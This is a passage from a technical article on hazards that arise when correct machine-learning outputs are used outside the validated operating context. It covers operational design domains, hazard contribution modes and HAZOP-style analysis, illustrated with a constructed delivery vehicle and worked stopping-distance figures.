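# Correct Machine-Learning Outputs Used Outside the Operational Design Domain

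## What the hazard is and the terms used to describe it

A machine-learning component is a trained model, together with the processing before and after it, that performs one function in a larger system, such as finding pedestrians in camera images or a runway in the view from a cockpit. Engineers test the component under certain conditions, and someone then uses the system under different ones. The model may become less accurate. Its outputs may also stay as accurate as before and still lead to harm, because the rest of the system relied on something about the weather, the place or the sensor setup that is no longer true. Checking the model's accuracy will not reveal this second problem.

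In a constructed example, a small delivery vehicle has one forward-facing camera. A model marks pedestrians in the camera image, and ordinary software uses the marks to set the speed and to brake. The developer trained and tested the model on a large purchased collection of street photographs, some taken in rain and some at night. The developer then validated the model in the vehicle on the streets of one city, in dry daylight, and it did well. A few months later, the operator moves the vehicle to a hillier city where it rains a lot.

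On a wet slope a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The model marks her correctly, at the same distance at which it would have marked her in the first city. But the vehicle needs more road to stop on a wet slope than on a dry level street, and the braking software still assumes the dry street. The vehicle hits her, and the model's accuracy is exactly where validation left it. What the move destroyed is context validity, the property that the assumptions under which an output may safely be used hold in the actual conditions. (Braking too late on a correct detection is one of several hazard contribution modes, the ways in which a component's output, accurate or not, can help bring about a hazard.)

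### Hazard, validation, safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is that the vehicle is travelling too fast to stop within the distance at which it detects people. The rain, which most people would call the hazard in everyday speech, is one of the causes of that state. The distinction is useful because the operator can limit the vehicle's speed but can't change the rain.

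Validation is the check that a system is fit for its purpose. The U.S. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes it from verification, the check that engineers built the system to its specification. Machine-learning developers also use "validation" more narrowly. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to divide their data into three sets, including a "validation" set used during training and a test set held back for verification. So a developer who reports having "validated on rainy images" may mean only that rainy images helped to choose between versions of the model, which is little evidence of how a vehicle will perform in the rain.

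A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, as an example of this method, in which each safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the two. Brake tests on dry, level streets support a claim about braking on those streets. Once the example vehicle is in the second city, its operator needs a different claim, which the old tests do not support.

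### The operational design domain

The usual way to state the environment is an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a system or function is declared to be designed to work. The term comes from automated driving. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, issued the first version of its taxonomy of driving automation, J3016, in January 2014, using the term "driving mode". The revised *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that this term was dropped because it was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that characterise an ODD. It defines the ODD as the conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic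 or road features. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, has the same definition and credits it to the 2018 edition of J3016, so the wording has been stable for some time.

The definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is based on design intent, so a manufacturer can declare one without measuring anything. SAE International notes that the limits generally reflect what the technology can do, and adds in a footnote that revenue potential and risk management may also shape them. An ODD alone is therefore not evidence that the system works throughout it.

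The boundary of an ODD is also less strict in use than a list of conditions suggests. SAE International describes a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded over a short stretch, the feature can keep operating by using a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and it prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay faded for longer. Such a brief lapse need not count as an ODD exit. This seems sensible, but an ODD that allows brief lapses should state how long they can last.

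Aviation borrowed the term and applied it to one part of a system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition, which concerns the conditions in which "a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended". *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a constituent as a group of hardware or software items that implement one or more models along with their pre- and post-processing, which is roughly what "machine-learning component" means. EASA uses "operational domain" for the system as a whole, and developers refine that domain into the constituent's ODD during the learning process. Anyone who reads both literatures has to check whether an ODD belongs to the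 system or to one part of it.

The domains differ in more than name, because the conditions they cover can change as engineers derive one from another. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound) for an aircraft. A take-off component is assigned the part of the envelope from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model inside the component is assigned only the part from sea level upward, because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level. In service, heavy cargo versions of the aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component actually has to handle speeds up to perhaps Mach 0.5. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement, and it is impossible to tell which from the ranges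 alone.

There is little official guidance on how to draw these boundaries. Issue 2 of the concept paper, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024), makes both domains central, but Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, complain that developers get no further guidance on defining them. Stefani (2026) sees a related gap, in that the applicant must show that verification covered the whole ODD, but the ODD is often "a mere list". EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August 2026, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

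Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that a 2025 German specification also defines an ODD for AI systems in rail, and they would like to see ODDs for every use of AI. Their example is a model that inspects photographs of welds. Its ODD sets limits on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and the displacement of the piece in the picture (up to 5 millimetres). These limits almost entirely describe the images themselves, rather than surroundings such as roads and weather.

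### Four sets of conditions

Because the term ODD is used in several ways, it helps to distinguish four concepts. The ODD is the declared set of operating conditions. The validated conditions are those for which there is test evidence of adequate performance, and they may be narrower than the ODD. The model input domain is the set of inputs, with their distribution, for which the developer trained and tested the model. It includes images or sensor readings but not other parts of the system, such as the brakes. The actual conditions are those the system meets at a given moment in use.

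Suppose the operator of the example vehicle declares an ODD of paved streets in both cities, in daylight and in dry or rainy weather. The table classifies four conditions. A "yes" under the model input domain means that pictures taken in that condition resemble the training and testing pictures.

| Condition (constructed example) | In the ODD | Among the validated conditions | In the model input domain | Actual conditions at some point after the move |
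|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight in the first city | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Daytime rain in the second city | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Low sun shining straight into the lens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Night, at the end of a late round | no | no | yes | yes |

The accident falls under the second row. The operator had declared the condition in the ODD, and the training data included plenty of similar images, but evidence about the whole vehicle on a wet street was missing. A reviewer who checked only the ODD and the training data would not have found this gap.

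Low sun is a more familiar problem. The picture is within the ODD but is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike those in the training and test data, and the model may well overlook somebody. The National Academies give this as one reason systems perform poorly after deployment: they enter a part of the ODD that the training data covered badly or not at all. In this case the model's accuracy does fall, and testing it on such pictures would show the drop.

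The night row does not fit a common way of drawing these sets. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution entirely inside the ODD because developers generally collect data to represent an ODD specified beforehand. They concede that the two are unrelated in theory, and that some data may be in the training distribution but outside the ODD. Such data is normal when a developer starts from a purchased image collection, as in the constructed example. The model may detect pedestrians at night quite well even though the operator has declared that the vehicle is not for night use.

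A "yes" in the third column does not guarantee a right answer either. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work in which models handled some inputs from outside their training distribution and failed on others from inside it. The sets therefore describe only where there is reason for confidence.

The gap between the first two columns is the one an organisation can close by rewriting the ODD. University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems advises that developers may need to define further restrictions if they cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions. For the delivery vehicle, that would mean excluding rain from the ODD until someone has tested the brakes in it. The vehicle would then make fewer deliveries, so the organisation will always be tempted to declare a wider domain than the evidence supports.

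### Fault and functional insufficiency

Nothing in the delivery vehicle broke. Automotive safety engineers use different terms for harm that involves a broken part and harm that doesn't. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, such as a cracked lens or a dead computing module. ISO 26262 covers faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the specification or performance of the design that can lead to a hazard even when every part works as built. The particular circumstance that brings it out is called a triggering condition. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies.

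In the constructed accident, the insufficiency is a braking rule that ignores the wet slope, and the triggering condition is the rain. If a worn brake line had leaked instead, that would have been a fault, though the pedestrian could have suffered the same harm. The two problems need different remedies. Engineers often guard against faults by adding a spare, such as a second camera with a second copy of the model, so that the vehicle can still detect pedestrians if the first one fails. The spare would not help on the wet slope, because both copies would mark the same pedestrian at the same distance and the braking rule would still ignore the slope.

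SAE International similarly distinguishes a system failure, such as a computing module that stops working, from an out-of-ODD condition, such as the end of a traffic jam for a feature that drives only in traffic jams. Both can call for the same fallback, such as pulling over and stopping, so an observer cannot tell from the vehicle's behaviour afterwards which of them occurred. This distinction differs slightly from the one in ISO 21448, because an insufficiency can cause harm well inside the ODD, as it did in the rain.

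Different fields use different terms for this hazard. Dario and colleagues use the fault categories of dependability engineering, the study of what justifies trust in a system. Under those categories, an input from outside the ODD typically counts as an "interaction fault". An automotive engineer could classify the same event as an operating condition that the design didn't cover, and see no fault at all.

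### Covariate shift and concept shift

Changes in the world that affect a model can alter its inputs or the right answers to them. In covariate shift, the distribution p(x) of inputs x, such as images, changes, while the relation p(y | x) between an input and its right answer y stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes.

Covariate shift can occur when a medical imaging system is used in a new hospital. The National Academies describe systems that developers train on data from a university hospital and then deploy in one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, which may be common in the new hospital. In a hypothetical example, a model errs on 2% of patients in a common group and 20% of those in a rare one. If the rare group makes up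 5% of patients, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If it makes up half, the rate is 11%. The overall rate rises even though the model performs the same within each group, and every image may be of a kind included in its training data.

The hypothetical delivery vehicle can also illustrate concept shift if it has a second model that labels each lane as open or closed to it. Red tarmac marks a lane that delivery vehicles may use in the first city but a bus lane that they may not use in the second, so the model's answer for red lanes is wrong every time there. Because the images from the two cities can be identical, comparing new images with the training images would not expose the problem.

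Two related terms are easy to confuse with these. Dario and colleagues contrast covariate shift with semantic shift, which is new content in the scene, such as a class of object absent from the training data. Semantic shift differs from concept shift because a new kind of object does not change the right answer for the old ones. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use "data drift" to mean any significant change in the distribution of the data compared with the training data.

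The accident on the wet slope could have happened without either kind of shift. The vehicle would still have stopped too late if rain had been as common in the model's training pictures as it is in the second city and "pedestrian" had remained the right answer to the picture. If the developer had instead designed the model to output the command "brake" or "carry on", the move to the second city could have been a concept shift wherever the camera cannot see how slippery the road is, because the right command for a pedestrian at a given distance would have changed with the grip of the tyres.

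## Finding these hazards and telling them from model errors

Safety engineers often study a part by listing the ways it can fail and tracing how each failure affects the system. This method misses the hazard on the wet slope because the pedestrian detector didn't fail. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) propose hazard contribution modes, which cover outputs that are not failures as well as those that are. They want analysts to use these modes alongside the traditional list.

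### Hazard contribution modes

The scheme sorts hazardous outputs into four modes, according to whether the performance was expected and whether the output was accurate or "with error". Performance is expected if, for the inputs the system requirements cover, the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation. It is unexpected if it involves an output, or an effect on the wider system, that nobody anticipated and validation did not reveal.

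Smith and colleagues illustrate the "expected and accurate" mode with a lane-keeping function in an automated car, in which a model finds the lane markings and estimates the distance to them. The training data left out places where roadworks had removed the markings, and the model can still detect the old ones. It locates them correctly and measures the distance accurately, but the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. They add that experienced human drivers make the same mistake.

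In one example of an "unexpected and accurate" output, an unmanned aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. It has learned to bank left, which is a legitimate way out of many situations. It then meets a human-piloted aircraft head-on at short range, in airspace where the rules require both aircraft to bank right. The pilot banks right and the unmanned aircraft banks left, so they turn towards the same side. The manoeuvre was optimal by the reward the developer chose, but that reward presumably took too little account of the rule.

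The two modes with error are closer to what most people mean by a model error. For example, a car may overestimate its distance to the lane because nobody allowed for errors from the placement of a sensor (expected, with error). A detector with good average scores may also miss a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background (unexpected, with error).

Judging whether an output is "accurate" can involve three separate thresholds for its error. Error is the difference between the output and a reference value, which is the ground truth where there is one and otherwise the best value under the developer's objective. The accuracy bounds limit the error of an accurate output. The requirement may allow a larger error. The safety threshold is the error beyond which the system can enter a hazardous state. In a constructed example, a component reports the distance to the edge of a narrow lane,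 and an estimate more than 6 cm too long can put a wheel over the line.

| Error in the reported distance (constructed example) | Accurate (within 10 cm) | Meets the requirement (within 30 cm) | Safe (at most 6 cm too long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm too short | no | yes | yes |
| 3 cm too long | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 cm too long | yes | yes | no |
| 20 cm too long | no | yes | no |
| 50 cm too long | no | no | no |

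With an error of 8 cm, the component is accurate and meets its requirement but still endangers the car. A careful developer would tighten the requirement until it lay inside the safety threshold. But a new setting can change the safety threshold without changing the thresholds for accuracy and the requirement. If the developer validated the component in wide lanes, where an estimate 25 cm too long did no harm, an 8 cm error was safe there but is unsafe in the narrow lane. On the wet slope, no error is small enough to be safe, because even a perfect detection comes too late. Smith and colleagues represent safety as a range of acceptable error and admit that this is a simplification.

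Use outside the ODD seems to fit two of the four modes, depending on whether one classifies the model's output or its effect on the vehicle. The detection on the wet slope was "expected and accurate" as an output, since it matched what validation had led everyone to expect, but "unexpected and accurate" in its effect on the vehicle. Smith and colleagues trace unexpected performance to misconceptions about the operating environment or the surrounding system, and suggest dataset shift (a change in the data between training and use) and insufficient validation as causes.

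Their account of causes suggests a way to decide whether the accident was expected. They say the "expected and accurate" mode can appear when the safety analysis had identified a dangerous condition but the developers didn't account for it. So the accident is expected if the operator's analysis listed wet roads and nobody acted on it, and unexpected if nobody had thought of wet roads. The answer affects the remedy, because they think prevention can manage most expected modes, while unexpected ones depend more on detection and recovery at run time.

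The scheme's preventive remedies fit less well. For accurate but hazardous outputs, Smith and colleagues recommend including the known dangerous conditions in the training and validation data, penalising them in the training objective, and testing the model on them. These measures all act on the model, and adding more pictures of rain to the training data would not change its detection on the wet slope. They also propose fully defining the operating environment, but chiefly as a defence against dataset shift, which need not occur on the slope. They say that a component's contribution often depends on other components and their interactions, but they leave that analysis, which the wet slope requires, out of their scope.

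### Three meanings of "correct"

In the example of the removed lane markings, the model output the right distance to the old paint, but the paint no longer marked a lane. Whether that output was correct depends on what "correct" means. People use the word in at least three ways, and they often mix them when arguing about whether "the model was wrong".

An output can be correct because it is true of the world, as when a pedestrian is where the model marked her. It can also be correct because it meets the component's requirement, which may tolerate some error or ask for something other than the truth. Or people may call it correct because the component is behaving as it did in validation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses both of the first two senses. It defines a response as correct when it is the required response, and a model as correct when it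 agrees, over its entire input space, with the true function from inputs to responses, which is usually unknown. The two definitions coincide only if the requirement matches the truth.

The weakest of the three senses of "correct" is that the model behaves as it did in validation. Pai points out that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives the same response to an identical input, right or wrong. The model that labels red lanes as open to delivery vehicles behaves in the second city just as it did in the first, but it is wrong about every red lane there. The detector that misses the pedestrian in low sun is not correct in any of the three senses. On the wet slope the detector is correct in all three, so the slope is the clearest example of a hazard without a model error.

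Whether a hazard counts as a model error can also depend on where the analyst draws the component's boundary. Pai studies an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera and a model to detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. A simple rule confirms a sign when the model has detected it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. Pai includes this rule in the machine-learning component, but the earlier study from which he took the example puts it in the braking controller. A failure of the rule would therefore be a machine-learning component error only under Pai's boundary, even though the aircraft is the same. Analysts should define the boundary before judging whether the component's output was correct.

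### A guarantee with a false assumption

Engineers can write the relation between a component and its surroundings as a contract, "if assumption A holds, guarantee G holds". For the delivery vehicle, A is that it travels at no more than 15 m/s, starts braking within 1 second, and can decelerate at 5 m/s² or more. G is that a detection at 45 m comes early enough for it to stop. The developer promises that G holds whenever A does, and has brake tests to support this.

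In rain the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², so A is false. The component still complies with its contract, which promises G only when A is true. But the vehicle's safety case depends on G itself, which it infers from A and "if A then G". When A is false, that inference no longer supports G. G may still be true, perhaps because the vehicle happens to be driving slowly, but nobody has reason to count on it to protect the pedestrian.

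Pai describes a contract of this type in earlier work on pedestrian detection by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in which the component must reach certain performance figures when its inputs meet stated assumptions. In the wet-slope example, the inputs meet those assumptions and the detector performs as required, but the vehicle still hits the pedestrian. A contract about inputs therefore needs a second contract alongside it that covers brakes, tyres and roads.

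Pai's aircraft shows how much can lie outside the model's own figures. He starts from a safety target, that the component should fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, and works down to a requirement on the model. If the model misses the sign in at most 10% of images, and seven misses out of twelve mean no confirmation, the chance of failure is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ (12 choose i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12,

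which comes to about 0.00005, comfortably within the target. (The formula treats the images as independent. Pai concedes that successive video images are not, so he uses it to set the requirement and says that developers can't use it to verify that they have met it.) He also lists assumptions, including that the camera is calibrated and stably mounted and that the scene holds nothing that could pass for a "no entry" sign.

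The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 m/s, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow it by at most 6 m/s², and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 m. Stopping therefore takes 15.43 × 3 + 15.43² / (2 × 6), or about 66 m, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Suppose ice on the taxiway halves the deceleration to 3 m/s². Stopping would then take 86 m, so the aircraft would run past the sign even if the model detected it in the first image. In Pai's fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, the alert can malfunction by sounding when it isn't required or by staying silent when it is. The tree doesn't include a correct alert on an icy taxiway. This is reasonable because Pai sets emergency braking outside his scope, but someone else then has to analyse that case.

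### Whether "correct" means anything outside the specification

A sceptic could argue that this whole subject is confused because requirements apply only within the ODD. On this view, no response is required outside it, so nothing the model does there can be correct or incorrect. Pai's definitions give this some support, because he defines correctness over the model's input space and uses "operational design domain" for the description of that space.

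The objection works against one of the three meanings. If the requirement stops at the edge of the ODD, it makes little sense to praise a component for meeting it on the far side. But a pedestrian is 45 m away whatever the ODD includes, and a person with a tape measure can check. An engineer can also feed the model a stored image from validation and see whether its response has changed. (In the constructed accident the operator had declared rain to be within the ODD, so there the objection doesn't even arise.)

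It is harder to judge whether an output was correct when the output is an action. Measurement cannot settle whether an aircraft should have banked left, for example. Smith and colleagues say that the "unexpected and accurate" mode can occur where there is no ground truth, and "accurate" then means only that the action was best under the developer's objective. Saying so would be clearer than calling the manoeuvre correct.

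Accepting too easily that outputs outside the ODD are neither right nor wrong also creates a practical problem, because a developer who holds that view can close every such incident as misuse. Pai leans the other way on abnormal inputs, attributing failures on them to an inadequate definition of the ODD and the input distribution, much as aviation attributes fragility in conventional software to defective requirements. On that view, a harmful output just outside the ODD is a reason to ask who set the boundary and whether it was adequately defined.

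### Three constructed cases

The following cases all use the delivery vehicle with hypothetical numbers, and the model's output is correct in each. The vehicle travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and begins braking 1 second after its software estimates that a pedestrian is 45 m away.

Moving a sensor can make a distance estimate wrong even when the model's output is correct. For example, a model marks a pedestrian's outline in a camera image, accurate to the pixel, and software computes her distance from the position of her feet. On flat ground, distance = f × h / d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is its height above the road, and d is how many pixels her feet are below the horizon. The software uses h = 1.5 m, but a mechanic has moved the camera to a new bracket at 1.2 m and nobody has updated the formula. With f = 1,000, the feet of a pedestrian 40 m away are 1,000 × 1.2 / 40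 = 30 pixels below the horizon, so the software computes her distance as 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 m.

The software overestimates every distance by 25%, so when it computes 45 m, the pedestrian is 36 m away. Stopping on a dry road takes 37.5 m, so the vehicle reaches her at nearly 4 m/s. A developer who compared the model's outlines with hand-drawn ones would find no errors. The hillier city can cause the same error even when the camera is at its proper height of 1.5 m. If the road 40 m ahead is 30 cm higher than the flat ground the formula assumes, the software computes 50 m.

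**Weather.** Stopping distance is v × t + v² / (2a), where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 15 m/s with a 1 s delay, a vehicle on a dry road (a = 5 m/s²) needs 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 m. If the delay begins 45 m from a pedestrian, the vehicle stops with 7.5 m to spare. On a slippery road (a = 3 m/s²) it needs 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 m, which is 7.5 m too long, and it hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). The detection and the distance were both correct. At 13.7 m/s, a reduction of less than 10%, the vehicle could have stopped within 45 m on the slippery road, but this would have required knowing in advance that it needed to slow down.

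A model reads speed signs, and the planning software uses the numbers to set the maximum speed. The developer worked in a country that posts limits in miles per hour, but the operator sends the vehicle across a border to a country that uses kilometres per hour. The model correctly reads a sign there as "60". The planner treats this as 60 mph, or 97 km/h, so the vehicle may exceed the legal limit by more than half if the motor allows it. At 97 km/h, its stopping distance on a dry road is 99 m, compared with 44 m at the legal limit. If the developer had designed the model to output a limit in miles per hour instead of the number on the sign, the same mistake would have been a model error, caused by concept shift, and a different team would have received the complaint.

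### Applying a HAZOP to the context

To find such cases before an accident, a team can adapt the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured review that the chemical industry has used since the 1970s. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the team combines an item (a valve), a parameter (flow) and a guideword ("too much"), then asks what would happen. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) sets out four steps: form a team of experts, divide the system into elements, consider the deviations of each element, and identify hazards, causes and mitigations. Common guidewords include "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than".

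The premise of the method is that a problem arises only when something deviates from what the designers intended. If the team applies the guidewords to the model's output, the wet slope escapes them, because a correct detection deviates from nothing. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe the premise a little more broadly, as deviation from "design or operating intentions". A dry road is an operating intention, if often an unwritten one. So the team should hold the output correct and apply the guidewords to the context:

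1. Choose one output and the function that uses it. Suppose that the output is true.
2. Read the formulas and rules of that function, and list every attribute of the context that affects what it does.
3. Write down the intended value of each attribute, which is normally its value during validation.
4. Combine each attribute with each guideword, and drop the combinations that have no meaning, such as "reverse camera height".
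5. For each remaining combination, work out what the vehicle will do with the true output, in numbers if possible.
6. Record the possible cause, the effect and the protection.

Most of the columns in the worksheet below come from SHARD, a variant of HAZOP in which analysts follow data as it moves between software functions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the standard SHARD columns. The "output held correct" column was added for this worksheet.

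| Context attribute and intended value (constructed example) | Guideword and deviation | Possible cause | Output held correct | Effect | Detection and protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height: 1.5 m | Less: 1.2 m | New bracket | Outline of the pedestrian | A true 40 m reads as 50 m, and braking starts 9 m late | Measure the height after every refit and update the formula |
| Road ahead: level with the vehicle | More: 0.3 m higher at 40 m | Hills | Outline of the pedestrian | A true 40 m reads as 50 m | Take the gradient from a map |
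| Deceleration: 5 m/s² | Less: 3 m/s² | Rain | Pedestrian at 45 m | Stopping takes 52.5 m | Limit the speed to 13 m/s on wet roads |
| Delay before braking: 1 s | More: 1.6 s | Computer slows down in hot weather | Pedestrian at 45 m | Stopping takes 46.5 m | Measure the delay and lower the speed when it grows |
| Unit on speed signs: mph | Other than: km/h | Route across a border | The number 60 | Vehicle may travel at 97 km/h | Set the unit from the vehicle's location |
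| People at the kerb: they wait for a gap | Other than: they step out and expect traffic to stop | Local custom | Pedestrian standing at the kerb | Vehicle keeps its speed until she is in the road | Slow down for anyone at the kerb |

The first five rows can be read directly from formulas or settings, but only a team member who has walked around the second city would find the last one. This dependence on what the team knows is a general weakness of the method. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) says that a study's success depends greatly on the analysts, that there is no systematic way to adapt the guidewords to a new field, and that the number of combinations grows very quickly when the team considers too many deviations. Starting from the function that uses the output keeps the list of attributes short but misses some.

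A worksheet with one deviation per row also misses hazards that arise only when deviations combine. Suppose the new bracket holds the camera at 1.35 m, so a computed distance of 45 m is really 40.5 m. On a dry road the vehicle needs 37.5 m and stops in time. If the camera is at its proper height but a damp road limits braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 43.1 m and again stops in time. With the lower camera on the damp road, it needs 43.1 m but has only 40.5 m, and it hits the pedestrian. A team can't check every pair, but it can look at pairs that reduce the same margin, as these do. The worksheet can also be the start of a written record of assumptions.

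### Classifying a finding

When a review, test or accident reveals a hazard, someone has to decide whether to send it to the people who train the model. The simplest check is to ask whether a perfect model would have made any difference.

1. Name the output in question and what it should be true of, such as the outline in the image or the distance in metres.
2. Replay the event, in simulation or on paper, with the true value in place of the output and everything else as it was.
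3. Replay it again with the original output, but with the context at its validated values.
4. If only the true value removes the hazard, record a model error. If only the validated context removes it, record a loss of context validity, and change the attributes one at a time to find the false assumption. If either change is enough, or if it takes both, record both. If the hazard survives both changes together, the system was already unsafe under its validated conditions.
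5. Compare the actual conditions with the ODD. If they lie inside it, the evidence did not cover the declared domain. If they lie outside, the event involved an ODD exit, and the next question is why the system or its operator carried on.

For the pedestrian whom the detector misses in low sun, replacing the output with the true value removes the hazard. Changing only the context does not, because step 3 keeps the original output, in which she is absent. (A better image might have produced a better output, but that is a question about the model.) On the wet slope, changing the context removes the hazard and correcting the output does not. In a mixed case, the detector first marks a pedestrian at 36 m on the slippery road. Neither perfect detection at 45 m nor a dry road would have been enough on its own, because the vehicle needs 52.5 m to stop on the slippery road and 37.5 m on a dry one.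 The finding belongs to both teams, since a fix by only one would reduce the impact speed without preventing the collision.

The red bus lane gives a different mixture, as is typical of concept shift. Getting the right answer or returning to the first city would remove the hazard.

With the lowered camera, the result of step 2 depends on where the team draws the component's boundary. The hazard remains with a perfect outline but disappears with a perfect distance. A team that counts the distance formula as part of the component will therefore record a component error, and a team that doesn't will record only a loss of context validity. Step 3 leads both teams to the camera height, which is what needs fixing. Retraining the model on more outlines would waste money under either label.

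### What published HAZOP variants would catch

Several groups have adapted HAZOP to software, robots and learned models. The reason, according to the study of the unmanned protective vehicle, is that the standard has no guidewords for an automated vehicle's tasks. Most of the adaptations are meant to find causes of wrong outputs.

In their HILLS method, Qi and colleagues divide a system into three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera. In one system-level example, labelled "no action", the camera sends no data and the vehicle follows an erratic trajectory. The mitigation is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, wrong labels lead to low prediction accuracy. They add the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker)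 and "incapable" (for data that people can't label), all of which describe faulty data or settings.

Qi and colleagues do not list the water as an element. They mention a current only to explain why a vehicle that takes no action will drift. Two of their rows on localisation are closer to the context. One attributes a wrong position to excessive slip, and the other attributes it to a mismatch between hardware and model. The lowered camera could be analysed as a mismatch of this kind, but the slippery road probably could not be included unless the team added the road as an element. The paper's tables show only part of the full analysis, so this judgement is about the elements and guidewords, not everything Qi and colleagues found. HILLS does favour context hazards in one way, because the analysis starts at the system level and a team is allowed to stop before it reaches the inside of the model.

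*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) covers the outside world in much more detail. Its model of computer vision includes light sources, the medium the light travels through, such as air, the objects it reaches, the camera and the algorithm. Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guidewords, which gave 884 combinations. Some combinations produced several entries, and after a year of work the list had 947 meaningful ones. In one entry, a reflecting object is so close to the camera that the algorithm mistakes the mirrored scene for the real one. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes a later version with more than 1,000 entries.

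There is good evidence that the checklist identifies difficult images. Zendel and colleagues had six experts pick out the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, and look for them in three standard test datasets. No dataset contained more than 76 of them. The researchers then ran six algorithms on the images. On every dataset, every algorithm had a higher error rate in the areas marked as containing these entries than over the whole image, by factors from 1.05 to 2.23, although missing reference data made one dataset rather unreliable.

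But they define a hazard as whatever causes a loss of information, which rules out most of the cases above. Raindrops that blur the picture count as a hazard, but a wet road in a sharp picture and a legible "60" don't, because no information is missing from the image. A team could find the lowered camera by applying "where else" to the camera's position, but might then discard it because the picture is as informative as before. Before using the checklist, the evaluators must describe the goals of the task and its intended environment. They could usefully add what the rest of the vehicle relies on, though the procedure doesn't ask for it.

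SHARD may do better with the speed sign. Its "value" guideword originally covered data that arrive with the wrong value, but the number 60 arrives correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* adapts the guideword for a robot and lists "misinterpreted sensor data" as an example, which fits a planner that mistakes kilometres for miles. Because analysts using SHARD examine each transfer of data between functions, they would at least examine the point where the number loses its unit. They would probably not think of the wet road there, because no data about the road pass between the model and the brakes.

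A team worried mainly about roads and weather might prefer to start with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Qi and colleagues describe as concentrating on unsafe control actions and the control loop around them. They chose HAZOP because it is easier to carry out and explain, and left STPA for future work. An STPA analyst would start from the command to brake and ask when it could come too late, and a slippery road is one obvious answer.

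## Writing the operational design domain of the system

The HAZOP worksheet for the delivery vehicle already contains part of an ODD, because each row names something about the context that must stay near its intended value. To complete the ODD, the operator has to decide how far each value may move and add the conditions that did not appear in any formula. A workable order is to describe the intended use, choose attributes, set measurable limits, state the forbidden combinations, say how someone will observe each attribute, and compare the result with the place where the vehicle will work.

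### Choosing the attributes

One or two sentences can describe the intended use. In the constructed example, the vehicle delivers parcels on the streets of the second city between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with nobody on board and a dispatcher who can stop it remotely. This use already involves streets, daylight and a radio link.

One way to write an operational design domain is to start from a map. Under the best practice of AVSC, a consortium of companies that develop automated vehicles, the author identifies the road network, characterises its fixed infrastructure, identifies the constraints within it and then writes a narrative. This suits a vehicle with known routes, but the author must already know which features of a street matter to the vehicle.

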